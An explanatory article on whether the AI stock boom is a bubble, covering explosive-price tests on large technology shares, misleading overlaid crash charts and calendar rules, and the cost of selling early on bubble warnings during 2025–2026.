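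*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applied a test of this kind to seven large technology companies, using prices up to early 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia had explosive periods, while Amazon, Meta and Apple did not. Nvidia's result was by far the strongest, at 4.155. A result above 2.657 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Other tests gave different answers. Using an older method, *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) found bubbles in nearly every stock in nearly every period. Using a stricter one, it found them after 2022 in most chip stocks but in only one of the large technology companies, Alphabet. *From Innovation to Speculation*, by Basele, Phillips and Shi, found signs of a bubble in most of the seven companies, especially Nvidia.

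Detecting explosive behavior in a share price can be of little help in timing a crash. Microsoft's shares behaved explosively almost without a break from February 2019 to January 2026, and their price roughly quadrupled.

Share prices in autumn 2026 provide a small check on the first of these studies. According to Charlie Bilello's figures, by 25 October the four companies with explosive prices were an average of 16.5% below their highs, compared with 11.3% for the other three. The first group fell further, as expected, but seven companies are too few to show that the test works.

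These tests also can't distinguish a bubble from a business that is growing extremely fast. Nvidia's share price could rise at an accelerating rate because its profits did.

### Why overlaid charts are convincing

In February 2014, a chart that overlaid the Dow's recent path on its path in 1928 and 1929 spread widely on Wall Street. The two lines matched closely up to the point just before the 1929 crash. No crash followed, and the Dow finished 2014 up 7.5%.

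The two lines had different scales. The Dow had roughly doubled between early 1928 and its 1929 peak, but it had risen only about a third in the period up to the start of 2014. Stretching one vertical axis made the two climbs look the same size. If the pattern had continued, the fall of about 50% that would erase the 1928–29 climb would have matched a fall of only about 25% in 2014.

A high correlation between two indexes doesn't show that they rose by similar amounts. If one rises in a straight line from 100 to 200 and the other from 100 to 130, their correlation is a perfect 1. Any two fairly steady climbs will be highly correlated, even if one is much larger than the other.

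Whoever draws the chart can also choose where the older line begins. The Dow had about 30,000 trading days before 2014. Even if only one starting date in a thousand gave a close match by chance, there would be about 30 such dates to choose from, and the one just before a crash makes the most striking chart.

Kadoa's chart of the 2026 selloff removes most of this freedom by starting every line at a record close and measuring every fall in percent on the same scale. But it shows only eight of the 16 falls that exceeded 15%, and none of the 40 that stopped short of that. A reader who looks only at the lines would think that falls usually become severe, although the text above them gives the full count.

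Past patterns can also support optimistic forecasts. On 1 November 2026, the data firm Barchart posted that the S&P 500 had been higher a year after every midterm election for 75 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). That period covers about 19 elections. The index rises in roughly three-quarters of all one-year periods, so 19 gains in a row would happen by luck about once in 240 tries. Someone who checks a few hundred calendar rules would expect to find one that good by luck.

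### The cost of being early

*Has the AI bubble burst?* (Sy, 2025), a column in The Philippine Star on 10 November 2025, cited warnings from Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. The S&P 500 had last closed at 6,728.80. Its record eleven months later was 16% higher.

An investor who sold after that column and held cash would have earned a little under 4% by 20 November 2026. The S&P 500 had by then risen 2.7% since the column, or about 4% with dividends, so selling had returned roughly the same as holding the index. By 2 December, the index was up 10% since the column, and the sale again looked like a mistake.

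Betting directly against a boom is harder. Greenwood and colleagues found that prices in the industries that eventually crashed rose another 30% on average after the run-up first met their test. Computer hardware shares rose another 113% over 17 months.

In a much older example from Goetzmann, shares in Genoa's Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution, doubled in 1602. An investor who sold the next year would have had to wait 80 years for the price to return to its earlier level.

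I/O Fund's *“Tech Bubble” Warnings Cost Investors a 550% Nasdaq-100 Run* compares years of alarming headlines with the index's rise. The 550% figure exaggerates the cost of heeding a warning, because an investor who sold could have bought back later, and the index had falls of 19% to 37% along the way. The fund also invests in technology companies, so it has an interest in the argument.

Selling in the summer of 2026 worked out better. On 8 June, after the Nasdaq Composite had lost 4.2% in a day, *Has the tech bubble burst?* (Sy, 2026) asked almost the same question as before. On 26 June, *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (Ma, 2026) reported that the boom might be near its end but could have a final surge first. Chip shares had peaked four days earlier, and the S&P 500 reached a record in October.

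UnHerd (2026) asked on 13 July whether SpaceX's share offering had burst the bubble, noting that the Nasdaq had passed 27,000 in early June and then changed little. An investor who sold at 27,000 missed a gain of about 2% by 6 October and avoided a loss of about 16% by 20 November.

A strategist quoted by Fortune (2026) on 16 August thought the bubble was moving from one kind of investment to another. Shares in software companies had risen on hopes that AI would make the companies more productive, then crashed on fears that AI agents would replace their products. Silver had also boomed and crashed, partly because of expected demand from data centers. If he was right, no single date could mark the end of the bubble.

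With so many warnings, some were likely to come shortly before a peak. Falls that looked like the end of the boom were also common. Jim Bianco, who runs a market research firm, ranked the AI selloff up to 30 October as only the seventh-largest in two years, according to 24/7 Wall St. His group of AI shares had set a record on 6 October, so it had recovered from all six larger falls.
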